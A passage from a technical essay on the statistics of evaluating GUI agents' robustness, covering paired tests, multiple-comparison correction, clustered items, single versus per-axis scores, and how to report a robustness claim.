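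If 15% of pairs flip between hit and miss, we would need about 3,200 pairs to show that zoom changes the hit rate by less than 2 points in either direction, even if the true change were zero.

### Classes of 28 to 44 tasks

At a 30% flip rate, a drop across AndroidReality's 116 tasks must exceed about 10 points to be significant. The overall drops for the six GUI-Owl agents, 13.4 to 24.6 points, would all be significant. Single classes have fewer tasks, so their thresholds are higher, at about 16 points for 44 tasks and 20 points for 28. Only two of the six class drops reported earlier for the 4B and 8B versions of GUI-Owl-1.5 exceed their thresholds.

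Ranking the classes is harder still. The 4B agent lost 25.0 points with state changes and 12.5 with action changes, but the difference between those drops has a margin of error of about 26 points. Results from the other agents add little evidence about the ranking, because all the agents attempted the same tasks with the same changes.

An individual change may affect too few tasks for any result to be statistically significant. Message notifications, for instance, apparently affected only five tasks. Even if all five outcomes flip in the same direction, as they did for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value (the probability of a result at least this uneven by chance) of 2 × (1/2)^5, or 6.25%. A p-value below 5% requires at least six flips.

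The usual error bars are also too narrow with so few items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small benchmarks and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 items, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did so even less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow.

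When a model gets every item wrong, the standard interval shrinks to a single point at 0%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for single scores, runs from 0% to 43% for zero successes in five tasks. The choice of interval matters much less with a few hundred items. Wang and colleagues used bootstrap intervals for their 390 steps and found that exact intervals differed by at most 0.2 points.

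According to Executive Gov, the US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance asking evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores. The main results for AndroidReality include neither.

### When one of 12 tests is significant

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. Twelve independent tests therefore give at least one false alarm with probability

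$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

GUI-Perturbed's 12 restyling tests use the same screens, so they aren't independent, and the 46% chance of at least one false alarm is only approximate. The expected number of false alarms is 0.6 whether or not the tests are independent. One significant result for restyling is therefore about what chance would produce, while nine for zoom is far more than chance would produce.

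The restyling result, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on direct instructions, is slightly stronger than one that only just reaches significance at the 5% level. Wang and colleagues mark it as significant at the 1% level. In 12 independent tests, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 11% of the time.

But the tests could easily have missed a small real effect. If restyling truly lowered every hit rate by 1.2 points, the average drop that Wang and colleagues measured, each test would have had only about a 10% chance of detecting it, so about one test in 12 would have been significant. A drop had to measure at least 3.8 points to be significant, so any significant result would have exaggerated the harm. Detecting a 1.2-point drop with 80% power would take about 7,600 pairs.

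Holm's correction limits the risk of any false alarm in a set of tests to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It works as follows:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is too large, and treat it and all the larger ones as not significant.

With 12 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0042 to be significant at the 0.05 level after correction for multiple testing. The published significance markings place the restyling result's p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, so it may or may not meet that threshold.

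The correction has to cover every test the researchers ran, including those they leave out of the paper. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for such tests, applies the correction to nine language models' scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 comparisons, one for each pair. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not significant, though all three would have passed an uncorrected test at 5%. Chandrahas had only the average scores, so the analysis couldn't pair the models' answers to each question. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

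*GUI-Primitives* applies Holm's correction across its seven spatial relations. GUI-Perturbed compares each test with the uncorrected 5% level.

### Counting the same screen 12 times

Pooling the flips from all 12 restyling comparisons gives a McNemar statistic of about 4.65 and a p-value of about 0.03. This does not reliably overcome the lack of power, because pooling counts each of the 390 screens 12 times.

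Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a result:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of results per group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 12 results per screen, 4.65 divided by the design effect falls below the significance threshold of 3.84 once ρ exceeds about 0.02. Even a very weak tendency for results on the same screen to flip together would therefore remove the significance.

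A mixed model can estimate this dependence from the data instead of assuming a value for ρ. Let p be the chance of a hit, and let x be 1 for the restyled version of a screen and 0 for the original. For configuration c (one model, wording and reasoning setting) and screen i,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_c + u_i + (\beta + w_i)\,x$$

The term α_c sets the starting level for the configuration, u_i is how easy the screen is, β is the typical effect of restyling, and w_i is how much that screen's response to restyling differs from the typical one. Leaving out w_i would repeat the mistake in the pooled test, because u_i affects both versions of a screen equally and so can't explain why several models fail together on the restyled version.

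In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend models of this general kind. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, these models often give narrower intervals than simple averages and can help find faulty questions. But they require more assumptions about the data.

### Steps from the same website

Different screens can be related too. GUI-Perturbed's 390 steps come from recorded browsing sessions, so several may show the same website, with the same menus and button styles. The NIST report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Shared websites don't matter for a claim about these 390 steps, but a claim about web pages in general has to account for the number of websites.

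A score can be much less precise when test items share a source. Miller found that standard errors on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, were three times as large after allowing for shared passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a model on sets of 100 maths problems. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between sets when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates.

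Qiu's estimates of ρ range from about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository to 0.74 for problems from the same template. If GUI-Perturbed had five steps per website, its 390 steps would be equivalent to about 340 independent steps at a ρ of 0.04, but only about 100 at a ρ of 0.74, which would double the detectable drop to 11 points. The calculation depends on the correlation between changes in outcome, which may differ from the correlation between scores.

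To account for the grouping of steps within websites, researchers can resample whole websites instead of single steps when they calculate intervals, but this requires many websites. In Qiu's tests, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates. With two code repositories, the figure was 53%. Collecting a few steps from each of many sites is therefore better than collecting many steps from a few sites.

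Adding test items doesn't reduce every kind of error. Scores given by AI judges also depend on the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. When Messing (2026) accounted for these factors in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, standard errors roughly doubled or tripled in two applications. The same problem could affect OSWorld-Pro, which uses an AI judge to score each subgoal.

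### The wrong test for a very large gap

Wang and colleagues compared direct and relational instructions with a two-proportion z-test, which assumes the two hit rates come from separate sets of items. Both rates came from the same 390 targets, so McNemar's test would have been the right choice.

The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. GTA1-7B had the smallest gap, missing about 28 targets with direct instructions and 133 with relational ones. A paired test would be weakest if no target was missed with both kinds of instruction. Even then, McNemar's statistic would be (105 − 1)² / 161, or about 67. The result would still be significant if correlation between steps from the same website reduced the 390 steps to the equivalent of only 23 independent ones.

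Comparisons within the relational results are less reliable because they use fewer targets. If the 390 targets were evenly divided among "above", "below", "left" and "right", each direction would have about 98. For GTA1, two directions would then have to differ by about 19 points for the test to detect the difference with 80% power. Pairing can't help because each direction has different targets.

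### Choosing axes before seeing the results

Researchers can also make many comparisons without formally testing each one. They may look at results by colour, size, position and type of software, then report the split with the largest gap. If 20 independent splits have no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 64%. A reader who sees only the reported split can't correct for the other 19.

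In AndroidReality, Liu and colleagues listed three of their 24 changes as "most influential" because all six GUI-Owl agents did worse with them. Selecting changes for their poor results tends to overstate the harm, because bad luck on a few tasks helps a change get onto the list. The list is a reasonable guide to what to test next, but measuring those three effects would require new tasks.

The blind-zone study avoided this problem by choosing the zones with the pasted icons and testing them on ScreenSpot-Pro, a separate dataset.

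Researchers can also write down the axis, the main comparison and the smallest change that would matter before running the test. *GUI-Primitives* set a ten-point threshold in advance for its check on whether models were really reading the screen. Heavy blurring lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hit rate from 22.0% to 16.7%. The drop was highly significant (p < 0.0001), but the paper reports that it fell short of the threshold. Without that threshold, readers could have mistaken a five-point change for a clear success.

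If researchers have only one dataset, they can look for weak axes in one half and test them in the other, but related items must stay in the same half. Qiu first split maths problems within each difficulty level, and found that most of the original questions used to make the problems in the first part also appeared in the second at another level. For GUI-Perturbed, all eight combinations of screen version and wording for a step should go into the same half, preferably with every other step from that website.

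## When one score is enough and what a robustness claim should report

A buyer usually has to pick one agent, and a developer with two versions of a model has to pick one to release, so both need a ranking. To rank agents or versions from a table of cell scores, somebody has to decide how much each cell counts. A plain average is a simple rule that anyone can check.

Splitting a benchmark also has no natural stopping point. Five axes with four levels each make 1,024 cells, which would leave ScreenSpot-Pro with fewer than two items per cell on average, so the score for each cell would be mostly chance.

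### Abilities tend to rise together

The best argument for a single score is that a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. If so, the average predicts performance in each cell fairly well, and it is much less noisy than any one cell's score.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard of AI models. Across the 96 model configurations with all 12 scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the mean correlation was 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings. A single weighted sum of the 12 scores captured 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 language models on ten benchmarks, where one factor explained 75% of the variation.

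A single score often indicates how models will compare under changed conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models on familiar data and on data from different conditions, such as new satellite or wildlife photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data generally did better on the other data too, though the link was weaker for some artificial changes.

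The evidence for GUI agents is more limited. Across ten models, scores on *GUI-Primitives*, the test of spatial relations, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with scores on ScreenSpot-Pro (p = 0.015). Leaving out one model at a time gave values from 0.62 to 0.86. With only ten models, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The same software ran both tests, so an error in handling a model's coordinates could lower that model's scores on both and make the correlation look stronger.

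### What a correlation across models leaves out

The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models. If d_i is the difference between model i's ranks on two tests, and no models are tied, then for n models

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation ρ depends only on the models' order, not their scores. If every model lost 40 points on relational instructions, the order would stay the same and ρ would be 1.

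*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as tool-using agents, which call software functions instead of clicking on a screen. Each model attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, plus 12 altered versions of every task. On Toolathlon, the benchmark that involves many software applications, the models' rankings with and without the changes were almost identical (ρ of about 0.98, calculated from the published scores). Yet Claude Opus 5 lost 11.6% of its original score, while GLM-5.2 lost 55.6%.

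On APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, ρ was only about 0.65. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered tasks, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on the altered ones, which put it seventh. GPT-5.6 Sol fell only from 85.5 to 80.6. A buyer who chose by the original score would have picked V4-Flash, which did far worse when its information was incomplete or wrong. A general measure of ability would not have helped much either, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost just 4.4% despite being only one point above V4-Flash on the index Xu and colleagues used.

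The evidence for one general ability is also more mixed than the averages suggest. Part of the correlation in Zhu's data exists because newer models are better at nearly everything, and removing the trend over time lowered the main factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Three factors also predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations between benchmarks are positive, but the one between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge is only 0.04. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data.

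One score is therefore enough for choosing between models if the benchmark's mix resembles the intended use and no kind of failure is especially harmful. It is also enough if one model leads in every cell. But a robustness claim is about how far one model's performance falls, which can't be determined from its rank or from a correlation across other models.

### Do the findings carry over to frontier models?

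Much of the detailed evidence on wording, zoom and target position comes from models with about seven billion parameters. Wang and colleagues list the lack of frontier agents as a limitation of GUI-Perturbed. Per-axis results for late-2026 frontier models are still scarce, and most compare different items instead of changing one condition for the same target.

*PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent results. It has 500 items each on spreadsheets, precise positions in text and professional software, all at a resolution of 1,024 by 768.

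| Model | Spreadsheets (%) | Text (%) | Professional software (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| GTA1-7B | 60.2 | 22.8 | 67.4 | 50.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 46.2 | 18.2 | 57.4 | 40.6 |

The frontier models are much better in every column, but their scores are uneven. On text, Fable 5 hit 90.2% of words and 70.4% of single characters. No frontier model got above 50% when it had to place the cursor immediately before, after or between words. The small models' text scores are harder to interpret, because 134 of the 500 items require a box and a model that outputs only a point gets zero on all of them.

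Even Fable 5's 97.6% on spreadsheets hides a weakness with row-resize handles, the thin lines between row numbers that a user drags to change a row's height. It hit 78.1% of them. The published percentages imply that it missed 7 of 32, and that these were more than half of its 12 misses on the 500 spreadsheet items. With so few handles, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate is wide, from about 61% to 89%.

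The spreadsheet results also provide some evidence about relational instructions. UI-Venus-2-9B, a small model trained for GUI work, hit at least 89% of ordinary cells and headers but only 3.0% of targets described by their offset from another cell. A score of 3.0% requires at least 33 such targets, and Fable 5 missed only five targets other than resize handles, so it must have hit at least about 85% of the offset targets. It therefore doesn't seem to share the small model's weakness, at least in a grid with labelled rows and columns, where a model can work out the target's name from the offset. A web page has no such labels, so we can't infer from this result how Fable 5 would do on "the button above 'Email'".

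The gap between icons and text seems to hold across benchmarks. Icons make up 38.0% of PointerBench's professional-software items but 57.3% of the failures, pooled across models. Icons were also overrepresented among GPT-6 Astra's misses on ScreenSpot-Pro.

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) reports per-axis results for newer models on robot tasks. It compares GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on the same tasks, changing one condition at a time. Poor image quality did the most harm to all four, but it lowered Sol's score by 0.77 and Opus's by only 0.20. Robot tasks don't measure how well these models click, but the results show that current frontier models can respond very differently to the same change.

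These results suggest that the 27- to 56-point drops in GUI-Perturbed should not be quoted as estimates for frontier models, but the drops are a good reason to run the same test on those models.

### The worst axis depends on the setting

AgentPerturb is evidence that developers can't find the most damaging axis once and test only that one afterwards. Each of its 12 changes pairs one of four information sources (the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the tool descriptions) with one of three kinds of fault (missing, irrelevant or incorrect information).

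On APEX-Agents, several combinations did similar damage, with incorrect procedures doing slightly more than the rest. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request did far more damage than any other combination. An agent tested only on APEX-Agents could therefore look reasonably safe from a fault that would often stop it on tasks like Toolathlon's.

These results come from the five models with complete breakdowns and from 25 tasks per benchmark, so the exact order of the combinations is uncertain. When information is missing, the agent must also ask for it before a simulated user will supply it, so this cell partly measures whether an agent asks questions.

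Robustness also depends on the software around the model. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent systems on 207 web and phone tasks with 42 kinds of interference, such as pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. The systems lost between 13.8% and 78.6% of their original success rates. Six of the seven used the same model, GPT-5.5, so much of that spread probably comes from the agent software and the platform. A claim that "GPT-5.5 is robust to pop-ups" would therefore be incomplete unless it also named the agent software and platform.

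### Combining several dimensions into one rank

Some evaluators measure several dimensions but still combine them. *OS-SPEAR* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 agents on safety, performance, efficiency and robustness, then averaged the four ranks.

| Agent | Safety | Performance | Efficiency | Robustness | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 1 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 5.75 |
| UI-TARS-72B-SFT | 4 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 6.75 |
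| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 6 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 7.00 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 9 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 7.50 |

UI-Venus comes first overall. For a user who doesn't mind paying more or waiting longer, efficiency shouldn't count, and GUI-Owl-32B would lead with a mean rank of 4.0. Anyone can make that adjustment because the researchers published all four ranks.

The robustness rank is also flawed, because it measures only the relative fall from each agent's normal success rate. Qwen3-VL-2B ranks second and UI-Venus tenth, even though UI-Venus's worst score under any of the ten changes (56.9%) is higher than Qwen's best (56.2%). Qwen succeeded on only 42.0% of steps to begin with, so it had less room to fall.

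Averaging over the ten changes also hides Qwen's weak point. Its mean score with the changes was 41.3%, less than one point below normal, but its score fell to 31.6% when irrelevant instructions were added to its prompt. Its score rose to 56.2% under another change, which offset much of that loss in the average. That change added the task's correct steps in scrambled order, so it may have worked as a hint.

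### What a robustness claim should state

Someone reading a robustness claim needs enough detail to tell whether it covers their own use. A claim should report:

- the axes tested, how strong each change was, and the relevant axes left untested
- the hit rate in each cell, with the number of items and a confidence interval
- the worst cell, even if the average looks good
- the flip rate and net change for each perturbation, with a baseline from repeated runs on unchanged screens
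- an average weighted to match the intended use, with the weights stated
- the test setup, including the model version, agent software, prompt, image size, coordinate format, reasoning setting, number of attempts and any extra tools.

The evaluator should choose the axes before seeing the results, based on the agent's intended use. This also answers the objection that splitting never ends, because the intended use limits which evaluation cells are needed. A company building a spreadsheet agent needs a cell for resize handles, but one building a hotel-booking agent probably doesn't. The evaluator should also include rare cells if a wrong click there could delete data or spend money. If a cell has too few items for a useful estimate, the evaluator should list it as untested in the claim.

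The last item on the list can matter more than all the others. In PointerBench, Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 3.1% because it usually gave coordinates on a scale of 0 to 1,000, although the prompt specified pixels. When Sacco and colleagues converted the coordinates, its score rose to 78.1%. Both scores are useful because the first applies to an agent that uses the model's coordinates directly and the second to one that converts them first.

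### One claim rewritten

Suppose a developer writes, "GTA1-7B scores 92.4% on ScreenSpot-v2 and is robust to changes in web pages." The benchmark score can't support the robustness claim. GUI-Perturbed has the data to write a better one. The margins of error for the score drops below are approximate and treat the 390 steps as independent.

| Screen | Instruction | Hit rate (%) | Fall from original (points) | Flip rate (%) |
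|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Direct | 92.8 | – | – |
| 70% zoom | Direct | 89.2 | 3.6 ± 3.2 | 10.3 |
| Restyled | Direct | 91.5 | 1.3 ± 3.1 | 9.7 |
| Smaller text | Direct | 92.4 | 0.4 ± 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Original | Relational | 65.8 | – | – |
| 70% zoom | Relational | 57.8 | 7.9 ± 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Restyled | Relational | 66.1 | −0.3 ± 4.6 | 21.5 |
| Smaller text | Relational | 64.0 | 1.8 ± 4.1 | 16.7 |

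With this table attached, the claim could read:

> On 390 steps from recorded web tasks, GTA1-7B hits 92.8% of targets (95% interval 90.3–95.3) when the instruction names the element directly and the page is unaltered. Of the conditions tested, it does worst on relational instructions at 70% zoom, hitting 57.8% (52.9–62.7). Restyling the page has no clear effect on the hit rate, though a fall of about 4 points remains possible. It does change the outcome for one in ten direct instructions and one in five relational ones. If 10% of instructions are relational and 20% of pages are at 70% zoom, the expected hit rate is 89.3%. The test does not cover phones, desktop programs, larger text, hidden targets or missing elements. The model gets one click per item, on a screenshot of up to 12.8 million pixels. Scores are averages of runs with and without written reasoning.

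The 10% and 20% shares are made up, and for a real claim they would come from usage records. The calculation also assumes that people who zoom out give the same mix of instructions as everyone else.

The claim still lacks a baseline flip rate from repeated runs on unchanged screens. Its last sentence also shows that the results average runs with and without reasoning. GTA1 did worse with reasoning, so a developer who always runs it without reasoning should report only the runs without reasoning.

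The rewritten claim is much longer than the original, but the extra testing is modest. Testing all 16 combinations of page version, wording and reasoning setting takes 6,240 clicks in total.

### Realistic changes and training to the test

A drop in a test score matters to users only if they encounter something like the change that caused it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered pages are unlike anything a real website would show, but argue that such pages can still reveal what a model relies on. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but results on unrealistic pages should get little or no weight in predicting how a model will perform in real use.

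OS-SPEAR adds random visual noise to screenshots and blacks out parts of the screen other than the target. An agent normally receives a clean digital copy of the screen, so random noise should be rare. Blacked-out areas are a rough stand-in for overlapping windows or content that hasn't loaded. They generally hurt the agents' performance more than the noise did, so an average over both would depend on how many versions of each the researchers included.

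Publishing the axes creates a different risk, because developers can train on them. The program that generates GUI-Perturbed's pages is public, and its relational instructions follow a fixed template. A model could learn that template without getting better at following the looser descriptions people use. Its score on that axis would rise, but a robustness claim based on the score would be less reliable.

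Such training doesn't always raise the score. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B in six ways, zooming out still significantly hurt performance in 23 of 24 tests. A developer with more computing power or a better method might raise the score, but the published score alone wouldn't show whether the model had learned the skill or the template.

Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the axes and the method but keeping the test items private. The program that generates the pages can also produce new ones for each round, with different websites, zoom levels and landmarks. Some instructions should come from people and not from a template. If a model does well on the public items and much worse on new ones from the same axis, its public score is not good evidence of robustness.
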